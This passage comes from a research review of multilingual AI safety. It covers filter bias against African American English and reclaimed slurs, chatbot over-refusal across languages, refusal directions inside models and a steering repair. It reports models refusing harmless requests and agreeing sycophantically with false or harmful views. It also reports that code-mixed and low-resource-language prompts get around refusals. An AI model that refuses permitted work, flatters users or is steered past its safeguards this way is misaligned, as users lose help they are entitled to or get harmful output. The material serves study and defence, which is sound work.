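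The team also built a guard model with 270 million parameters, small enough for operators with little computing power. It was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times larger, but ShieldGemma 9B's score of 53.1 is close to guessing. The small guard also had an advantage because Grok 3 wrote both its training examples and the test prompts. Although the test scenarios were new, the guard had already been trained on Grok 3's phrasing, so it may do worse on messages that people write themselves.

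A second small model detects whether a chatbot has refused. Its F1 score was over 90 in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70. The existing detector had no specific training in African languages and processes at most 512 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from processing longer answers in full.

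## Harmless speech that is blocked or refused

Safeguards also fail people when they block harmless messages or refuse harmless requests. Some of the earliest evidence concerns African American English, a dialect that many African Americans speak. In 2019, two teams showed that filters for abusive posts flagged tweets in this dialect far more often than other tweets, even though more data is available for English than for any other language.

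### African American English and abuse filters

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled. One classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Its overall accuracy was still higher on the dialect tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. With a 46.3% error rate on inoffensive dialect tweets, accuracy could reach 94.3% only if the workers had labelled at least 87% of the dialect tweets offensive.

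On a much larger collection of tweets, the classifiers marked tweets in the dialect as offensive or abusive more than twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. In a set of tweets from users who had stated their race in a survey, they labeled those by African Americans "offensive" 1.5 times as often. These comparisons assume that tweets from the two groups are equally offensive on average, which Sap and colleagues did not test. The bias also appeared in Perspective, a Google tool for scoring comments. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect, a score of 95%.

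Some of the bias came from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked online workers whether tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in the dialect, the workers answered yes 42.5% of the time when they had no information about the author, 33.1% when they knew the likely dialect, and 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Knowing the dialect had less effect on whether the workers themselves took offence, and that change could have been due to chance. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

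In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same pattern. They trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, then ran it on tweets by users whose language was typical of black or white Americans. The classifiers applied nearly every negative label more often to the black-aligned tweets. One labelled 17.3% of the black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets, a ratio of 2.7. For harassment, in another dataset, the ratio was 1.4. Nobody had labelled the test tweets, so these figures measure how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they did so wrongly. The difference usually shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared only tweets containing the same sensitive word, so vocabulary explains only part of it.

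### Reclaimed words and newer filters

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in five commercial filters, which were tested in 2024 with more than five million queries. The filters often treated words that name a group, such as "black", as signs of hate. They over-flagged counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate, and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. Google's filter marked 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless.

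Which error dominates can depend on the text. On a set of short posts with explicit language, Amazon's filter flagged 44.2% of the harmless posts and missed 20% of the hateful ones. On a set of partly machine-written statements that express hate indirectly, it flagged only 7.2% of the harmless ones but missed 51.9% of the hateful ones. (Wrongful removals on real platforms come up in a later section.)

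Language models still often misjudge reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation models and four general-purpose models on 300 English posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, to express pride or closeness. The models' agreement with these judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for a slur reclaimed in Black communities. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when their instructions defined both uses.

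WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every insult, so its output depended almost entirely on the slur. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WildGuard, because its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang gave it posts. The community members were also told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while WildGuard had only the text, though filters on social platforms often have only the text too.

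Dialect bias also affects reward models, which score a chatbot's candidate answers during training so that it learns to give the ones people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences in African American English. They also favoured answers in mainstream white English when the user had written in the dialect. This could make a chatbot less useful to speakers of the dialect, but it doesn't show that the chatbot would refuse them more often.

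### Harmless look-alikes and implicit hate in eleven languages

Most of this evidence comes from studies that cover only English and measure only one type of error. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) measured both types in eleven languages, using public test sentences that native-speaking experts had written or checked. The harmless sentences resemble hate speech on the surface, for example because they contain swearing, name a minority or quote an insult to condemn it. The hateful ones express implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, swearing or open insults.

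All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior adviser. They tested no Tuteliq product, but they argue for an approach that the company develops. They tested five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. The table gives both errors in three of the languages, in percent:

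| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Romanised Hindi: harmless flagged | Romanised Hindi: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 | 60.7 | 4.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 | 42.1 | 43.9 | 51.7 | 57.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3 | 15.0 | 43.4 | 49.7 | 22.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2 | 8.6 | 28.7 | 63.4 | 19.9 | 77.1 |
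| PolyGuard 7B | 60.7 | 0.7 | 69.0 | 15.9 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

The word list never flags romanised Hindi because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari. A test using only harmless sentences would make the list look fair to people who write Hindi in Latin letters, although it gives them no protection. The guard models also flagged fewer harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language, and missed more of the hate.

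PolyGuard flagged 60.0% of the implicitly hateful sentences in romanised Hindi and 56.7% of the harmless ones, so a flag is almost no evidence that such a sentence is hateful. In English, it also flagged far too many harmless sentences (60.7%), but it flagged implicitly hateful ones more often (99.3%).

The high over-flagging rates are partly a result of the test. The guard models are designed to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, and Sabadin and colleagues gave the models statements, presenting each one as if a user had typed it to a chatbot. The harmless sentences are also deliberately difficult, so a filter would flag a much smaller share of ordinary posts.

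#### Why Arabic and romanised Hindi stay near chance

AUC measures how well each system separates hateful sentences from harmless ones across all cut-offs (0.5 is chance). The table compares the AUCs with the judgements of native-speaking annotators. The annotators and the word list don't produce scores, so the table gives the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones, which is comparable to AUC.

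| System | Average of the other nine languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native-speaking annotators | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

In nine languages, the two larger guard models do much better than the small one. This is expected if they understand more of a sentence's meaning, since these sentences can't be sorted by their offensive words. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, the larger models do little or no better than the small one. The sentences in these two are not unusually hard, since annotators could tell them apart about as well as in the other languages.

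For Hindi, the most likely explanation is the script. Guard models rely largely on machine-translated data, which normally has Hindi in Devanagari, and Kabir and colleagues' tests in Bangla showed how little such training can carry over to Latin letters. But the toxicity classifier had its best AUC of all eleven languages in romanised Hindi, so at least one model can process the text. Arabic is harder to explain because it is one of PolyGuard's 17 training languages, and Sabadin and colleagues do not establish a cause. A developer who looked only at the average would see a large improvement from the bigger models and miss that users writing in these two forms got almost none of it.

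### Gaps that appear by chance

Measured differences between languages can also result from sampling error. Suppose a filter has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and each language is tested with 100 cases. Each measured rate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100). The expected gap between the highest and lowest rates is about three times that, or 9.2 points, so a ranking would show a "worst-served" language even though the filter serves all ten equally well.

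Sabadin and colleagues simulated the expected gap for tests of different sizes, again with a true error rate of 10% everywhere (in percentage points):

| Cases per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Researchers can test the gap between the highest and lowest error rates by shuffling the results between languages many times and seeing how large a gap arises when language makes no difference. This is better than the bootstrap, which researchers often use to measure uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from their own results. The gap can't be negative, so in the simulations the bootstrap interval never included zero, even when there was no real difference. A test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10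 points above the others, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

The implicit-hate sentences come from only about 20 templates per language, so many are similar and each adds less evidence. This makes the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent sentences. Qwen3Guard 8B's gap is still clearly real, because it missed 68.6 points more implicit hate in romanised Hindi than in English, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. But PolyGuard's over-flagging rates differed by at most 12.3 points between languages, which chance could explain, since it alone would give 12.6.

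### The claim that both errors have one cause

Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and under-protection have the same cause, which is that filters judge the words in a message instead of what the message does. They give the example of the sentence "don't tell your mum about our chats". An adult stranger who sends it to a 13-year-old may be grooming the child, while an older sibling may be planning a surprise present. A filter that judges only the words must treat both messages alike, so it will either flag the sibling or miss the stranger. They sort the published evidence into seven kinds of failure:

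| Failure | Main error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect penalty | Over-flagging | Tweets in African American English marked as offensive |
| In-group language mistaken for an attack | Over-flagging | A reclaimed slur used with affection |
| Names of groups treated as signs of harm | Over-flagging | Counter-speech that names a minority |
| Annotators' views built into the labels | Both | Annotators with racist beliefs who rate the dialect as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic |
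| Too little training data | Under-protection | Harmful requests answered in a low-resource language |
| Mixed languages or scripts | Under-protection | Implicit hate missed in romanised Hindi |
| Harm without marked words | Under-protection | A friendly request to keep a secret from parents |

Changing a model to block less harmless speech can also make it miss more abuse. When Chance and Chang added a line to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is allowed, the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But it gave lower risk scores to real insults as well as to reclaimed uses, which increased the risk of missing abuse.

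The evidence that the same people suffer both over-flagging and under-protection is much weaker. Studies of over-flagging mostly cover dialects and minorities in English, while studies of under-protection mostly cover other languages. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the overlap from the supposed common cause. In their own test, the two errors had a correlation across languages of −0.91 for the word list and −0.73 for the toxicity classifier, so languages with more of one error tended to have less of the other.

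The main example given of a model both over-flagging harmless sentences and missing hate in the same language is PolyGuard in Arabic. It flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language and missed 15.9% of the hate. But the differences between languages in PolyGuard's over-flagging are no larger than chance would produce, so there is little reason to think it really over-flags Arabic more than, say, German. The positive correlation between its two errors is statistically significant only if romanised Hindi, where it missed the most hate, is left out.

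Hartmann and colleagues provide better support. The commercial filters they tested over-flagged harmless content about LGBTQ people and missed implicit hate against them. However, this is evidence about speech concerning a group, not speech by its members.

Low AUCs also do not prove that a system judges text only by its words. In this test, the harmless sentences contain the swearing and slurs, while the implicit hate contains neither, so a system that relied on offensive words should do worse than chance, as the word list did in English with 0.43. PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English, well below the annotators' 0.99, but a model can fall short of people for many reasons. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, a failure to understand the text would explain the results just as well.

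Mislabelled training data is another possible cause. If annotators mark harmless dialect as offensive, even a model that understands the dialect may learn to flag it. Sabadin and colleagues question the simpler explanation, a shortage of data, because filters penalise African American English even though English has more data than any other language. However, having plenty of data in standard English doesn't mean that the dialect is well covered.

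Judging messages by their words probably causes many of the errors filters make, both when they block harmless messages and when they miss harmful ones, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the only cause or even the main one. No one knows yet whether filters that look at behaviour would treat languages more equally, because the tests needed to find out, with matched harmless and harmful messages about grooming, coercion or scams, don't exist. These filters would also need to read more of people's private conversations.

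### Harmless requests that chatbots refuse

Over-refusal by chatbots might be expected to be worse outside English, because a model that only partly understands a request may react to one alarming word. The published results conflict. MORBench, a set of 8,400 harmless prompts that sound harmful, seems to show the opposite. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, built it in seven languages, none of them low-resource. These are the shares of prompts that three versions of Llama 2 refused, in percent:

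| Model | English | Chinese | Italian | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

However, Pan and colleagues generated a separate pool of prompts in each language instead of translating one set, and kept the prompts that a model seemed most likely to refuse, based on its internal activations. This selection worked far better in English. Before it, Llama 2 7B refused 6% of the English pool and 15% of the Japanese pool, the reverse of the order in the table. The differences in the table therefore reflect how the prompts were chosen more than the languages themselves. Refusal rates also depended heavily on the model. Baichuan2 refused no more than 2% in any of the five languages, and ChatGLM3 no more than about 4%.

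*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on the same prompts translated into 12 South Asian languages. Each language had 125 harmless prompts, such as a question about the capital of Kerala, and the models refused between 4% and 9% of them overall. Small, older models had the highest rates. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Qwen1.5 7B refused 33.6% in Hindi, more than in any other language, although Hindi has more data than most of the others.

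Mistral refused 77 of 125 prompts in Punjabi, far too many to be chance. But Qwen's refusal rates of 23.2% in Marathi and 21.6% in Bengali differ by only two prompts. GPT-4o graded the answers, and it may sometimes have counted it as a refusal when a model said it could not understand Punjabi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote the prompts in English but report no answers to the English versions, so we can't tell from their results whether the models refuse more often in other languages than in English.

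*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) includes a comparison with English and provides the strongest evidence that over-refusal can be worse in other languages. The models refused 1.5% to 2.8% of harmless prompts in English, and they refused more in the Indian language in all 20 comparisons between English and an Indian language. On harmful prompts, some significant differences showed more refusals in English and others showed more in the Indian language, so the models were not simply more cautious in Indian languages. The size of the increase on harmless prompts is uncertain because the English rates are so low, but the increase is hard to dismiss because it appeared in every comparison.

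Other comparisons show no such pattern. Akinode and colleagues found no clear difference in refusals of harmless requests between English and African languages, and *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study in which one model refused some neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), switching the language of parts of a prompt had no detectable effect on refusals in four models. The test used only 50 harmless prompts, and its estimates ranged from an 8-point fall to a 6-point rise, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Dialect also made little difference in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of prompts with tweets in African American English and 39% of those with tweets in standard English, usually on the grounds that it should not judge or profile people.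 Two other models refused almost none in either dialect.

Some commercial models almost never refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 such questions per language. GPT-4o refused none in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. Across nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. By contrast, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B refused many harmless questions in IndicSafe, so the choice of model can matter more than the language. Some models refuse more often outside English, but not all do.

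Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers count refusals. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), the refusal detector that came with OR-Bench, a widely used English test of over-refusal, works only in English. For French and German, the researchers had to compile new lists of typical phrases from the models' refusals. Researchers who relied on the English detector could miss most refusals in Hindi and wrongly conclude that Hindi speakers get more help.

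## Measurements inside the models

A model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili may not have recognised the Swahili request as harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and still not refused. A model that can't recognise harm in Swahili has to learn more, while one that can may need only a small adjustment. The answers look the same in both cases, so researchers measure what happens inside open models, whose internal numbers they can read.

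### A direction for harm

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5 7B). Researchers usually take the list for the last token of a prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request. They average these lists over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the harmfulness direction *v*. A prompt's score is the distance that its activations h(x) reach along this direction:

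s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a model had only two activations, with an average of (7, 4) for harmful English prompts and (3, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6). The average harmful prompt scores 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8, and the average harmless one scores 3. Say the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5.5.

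In Swahili, the averages might be (4, 2) and (1, 0), which give scores of 4.4 and 0.8. The two kinds of prompt are still easy to tell apart, but both fall below 5.5, so the model answers both. A threshold of 2.6 would fix this without teaching the model anything new about harm. (Real models have no single threshold, but the picture is useful.)

### Evidence that models recognise harm and don't refuse

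Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that many real failures look like this Swahili example. They tested three small open models from 2024 in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language, machine-translated from English. Ten of the languages are high-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba), judged by their share of a large collection of web pages. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused:

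| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, high-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| **Average** | **87.9** | **43.9** | **1.1** | **9.9** |

Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near 10% in the low-resource languages, about nine times the high-resource rate. Some of the increase may come from errors by the grader, GPT-4o-mini. In a check of 600 low-resource answers, people judged that 473 were not refusals, but GPT-4o-mini labelled 32 of those as refusals. The test also doesn't separate harmful help from deflection, so the fall in refusals from 87.9% to 43.9% doesn't establish an equal rise in harm.

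Aziz and colleagues then computed one direction from all ten high-resource languages. Suppressing it sharply reduced refusals, which confirmed that it affects them. They used the same direction to score prompts in the other languages. In most of these languages, it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85, often where the model rarely refused. Harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. When the researchers artificially strengthened the direction, the models refused many more of these prompts, but the researchers had to strengthen it more than in high-resource languages.

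#### A repair that needs 64 examples

Their fix uses a small classifier that reads a prompt's activations. They train it mainly on high-resource examples and add 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, partly to set its threshold. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the activations, which pushes the model towards refusing. If it labels the prompt harmless, the system removes that direction. The model's weights don't change, and computing time increases by about 2% or less.

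Selectivity is the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. Here are the averages over the six low-resource languages and three models, with two existing methods retrained on the same data:

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |
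| Aziz and colleagues' repair | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |

Neither alternative outperformed the unmodified models. AdaSteer's 6.8 understates how well it can perform, though, since the version trained on its developers' own data averages about 29 in the same test.

The repair raised selectivity from 15.3 to 42.4 in Qwen, from 60.1 to 79.6 in Gemma and from 26.6 to 41.5 in Llama. High-resource data alone produced most of the gain in Qwen and Gemma, but it lowered selectivity to 19.0 in Llama, where only the target-language examples improved it.

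After the repair, Qwen and Llama still refused only about 32% of harmful prompts in Amharic. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless, so a better threshold might fix many of them. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but the model did not refuse even after the push, so a better threshold would not fix those. Some of Qwen's answers may have been incoherent, which the refusal rate does not measure.

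Another part of the test used harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The repair raised refusal rates on these prompts from 6–16%, depending on the model, to 60–89%. Pushing the model towards refusal on every prompt raised them slightly more. This part of the test had no harmless prompts, so it can't show that the repair is selective in these varieties.

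### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The harmless prompts in this work are ordinary instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones. A direction that separates the two might reflect subject or phrasing more than harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, checked this by training a classifier on English activations and applying it to nine other languages. They tested it once with ordinary harmless prompts and once with XSTest, an English set whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones (asking how to kill a computer process, for instance). These are the AUCs for six of the ten languages:

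| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5 7B, look-alikes | Aya Expanse 8B, ordinary | Aya Expanse 8B, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

On ordinary prompts, the classifier seems to work almost as well in Amharic as in English. On look-alike prompts in Amharic, it does little better than guessing. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap.

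Bad translation could explain part of the drop, though a check of translation quality makes this less likely. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small program, then translated them back into English and compared the result with the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about equally well, yet the AUC in Qwen fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. The check doesn't rule out bad translation, because it counts shared strings of characters, and the harm in a look-alike pair can depend on one word. Mistranslating that word would lower the score only slightly but could turn a harmful prompt into a harmless one.

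The classifier also learned only from English, so a low AUC shows that the English pattern doesn't carry over to Amharic. The model might still represent the difference in some other way. (The paper describes its 200 harmful prompts as safe requests, apparently by mistake, since XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones.)

A different measurement suggests the same. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the English direction was present in the difference between harmful and safe prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In the three models they report in detail, the share was under 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Harmful and safe prompts can still separate well when the share is low, if scores within each group vary little. But several of the shares were negative,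 including Amharic in Llama, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones. That is hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' AUCs for the same languages. The two teams used different prompts and layers. Oppong and colleagues also took their direction from English alone, and a direction pooled from ten languages may transfer better.

Adapting the prompts to local culture made little difference to these shares. In Llama, Swahili kept 27.3% of the English direction with literal translations and 27.7% with localised versions.

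### Clusters that are hard to separate

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* is one source of the view that Aziz and colleagues argue against. In it, Wang and colleagues studied 14 languages and found that the direction computed from one language, which they call the refusal direction, also controls refusals in the others. Strengthening the English direction, for example, cut Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%. They attribute failures outside English to activations for harmful and harmless prompts forming less distinct clusters in those languages.

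They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when each prompt lies close to its own cluster and far from the other, and near 0 when the clusters overlap. The table sets the scores beside the rates of compliance with harmful requests:

| Model | Separation: English | Separation: German | Separation: Yoruba | Compliance: English | Compliance: German | Compliance: Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
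| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% |

English has the clearest separation in all three models. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba is better separated than German, even though both models are far less safe in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues note this and suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score. Even so, poor separation can't be the main reason Llama refuses in German and answers in Yoruba. A shifted threshold would fit these figures better.

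In a reply to this work, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, and that the refusal direction worked less well there. She repeated the experiments with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B:

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Separation |
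|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

In this model, separation and safety are correlated. Strengthening the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect, even in those languages. So the shared direction works much better in languages where the model already refuses fairly well than in others.

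One of her findings complicates the case for weak recognition. The Bashkir direction best matched the English one several layers after the layer she used for the main comparison, and the Tajik direction best matched it at an earlier layer. A researcher who looks only at the layer that works best for English may conclude that a signal is missing when it is in another layer.

The results come from a single model and machine-translated prompts. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she is least confident about the Bashkir ones. She counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so the 92.0% compliance rate in Tajik is an upper limit on how often the model gave harmful help.

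### Broken-up words

Another possible explanation is tokenization, which can split words into fragments. Akinode and colleagues suspect that this causes the high rate of deflection in Amharic, which uses the Ge'ez script, but they did not test it. If splitting words obscures the meaning of a request, it may also keep a model from detecting that the request is harmful.

The number of tokens a model uses per word is linked to its general ability in a language, but not consistently. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models in 16 African languages. Tokens per word explained up to 52% of the variation in accuracy, but the relationship was statistically significant in only about half of the analyses.

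The largest set of safety results is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a choice between two prepared answers in 38 languages. One answer agreed with a false, biased or harmful view, and the other disagreed or refused. Mistral 7B preferred the agreeing answer 28% of the time in high-resource languages and 57% in the five languages with the least data, such as Khmer and Lao. In Mistral and Qwen, the rate rose with the number of tokens per word.

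Shah and colleagues call some of this causal evidence because Sarvam-M, a model with a token list designed for Indian languages, did well in those languages and badly in Khmer and Lao. But its developers also trained it on more Indian-language text, so the token list may not be the reason. A model that understood nothing would choose the agreeing answer roughly half the time, and in the least-resourced languages four of the six models averaged between 45% and 57%. Much of the rise could therefore come from models not understanding the language. The rise was also about as large on neutral subjects as on dangerous ones.

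Other results don't fit the token account well. In Balani and Panda's test, Qwen split Hindi into 5.3 tokens per word and Amharic into 5.2, but the AUC fell by 0.07 in Hindi and by 0.42 in Amharic. Romanised Bangla uses Latin letters, which token lists cover best, but most models recognised harm less often in romanised Bangla than in Bangla script.

Newer token lists offer a partial test of whether high token counts are the main problem. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that Amharic takes 9.7 times as many tokens as English with Llama 3.1, but only 3.1 times as many with Llama 4 and 2.5 times with Gemma 4. In Akinode and colleagues' results, Llama 4 Maverick still deflected 34% of the local prompts in Amharic and 19% in Hausa. It should have had little extra trouble with Amharic if token counts were mainly to blame. Fragmented words probably make comprehension worse, but a shortage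 of training text in the same languages could produce much the same pattern.

### Alarming words that lose their weight

In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) measured how much each word in a prompt contributed to a model's answer. They tested three small open models on English prompts and on versions that mix English into ten other languages. Harmful answers rose from 9% on English prompts to 68% on code-mixed ones in Phi, from 28% to 49% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 18% to 72% in Mistral 7B.

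When a model answered safely in English but harmfully in the mixed form, the alarming words usually had less influence in the mixed form. In one example, the word "destruction" had a weight of 0.92 out of 1 in English, while its Hindi equivalent had a weight of 0.33 in the mixed prompt. When both answers were safe, the weights were nearly the same. This is more consistent with the models failing to recognise harm than with them recognising it but failing to act on it.

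Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the context surrounding toxic words matters more than the words themselves. When they translated only the most toxic word of an English prompt into Bengali, Mistral's rate of harmful answers was 28%, compared with 64% for fully mixed prompts. With two words translated, the rate was 18%.

The size of the effect is doubtful. The paper compares English with mixed text, so it can't separate the effect of mixing from that of Hindi or Bengali, or of romanisation, since its Hindi and Bengali examples are in Latin letters. When Kabir and colleagues compared mixed text with the same prompts in Bangla script, mixing made little difference. The English and mixed rates may also rest on different numbers of prompts or runs, because every English rate in the general test corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 74, but most of the mixed rates do not. The paper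 relied on GPT-4o alone to classify answers as harmful.

### Which account fits which failure

A misplaced threshold best explains why a model fails to refuse plainly harmful requests in languages it understands fairly well. The clearest case is Gemma in Swahili, where the repair raised refusals of harmful prompts from 86% to 97%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 1% to 4%. Because the repair needs only 64 labelled prompts, it is a reasonable first step for a developer with an open model and few speakers to call on.

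Weak recognition fits the failures better when a harmful request closely resembles a harmless one, and when the model barely knows the language. Small models seem to miss much of the meaning in Amharic, given their results on the look-alike test, their poor results after the repair and their high rate of deflection. The title "Action failures, not representation failures" is therefore too strong for the evidence as a whole. The paper's narrower claim, that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, is well supported.

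If a model has had little training in a language, more safety training in that language may not help much. Shen and colleagues tested this in *The Language Barrier* by translating English training examples into high- and low-resource languages. They trained models to imitate good answers and, separately, to produce answers that people prefer. Safety improved in the high-resource languages but only slightly in the low-resource ones. Shen and colleagues attribute the small gains to pretraining, the earlier stage when a model learns from ordinary text. The gains that Azime and colleagues got from African-language safety examples don't necessarily contradict this, because the models that improved already had training in African languages.

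None of the teams that looked inside models compared the same prompts in native script and in Latin letters, so the question is still open for romanised text. Kabir and colleagues' classifier did badly on romanised Bangla when trained only on Bangla script, so a repair calibrated on standard Bangla might not protect people who type in Latin letters. This would be easy to check by adding 64 romanised examples and measuring again.

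These studies also can't explain why Grok was least safe in English. The measurements need access to a model's activations, and none of the teams had that for a closed commercial model.

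## Records from platforms and chatbots in use

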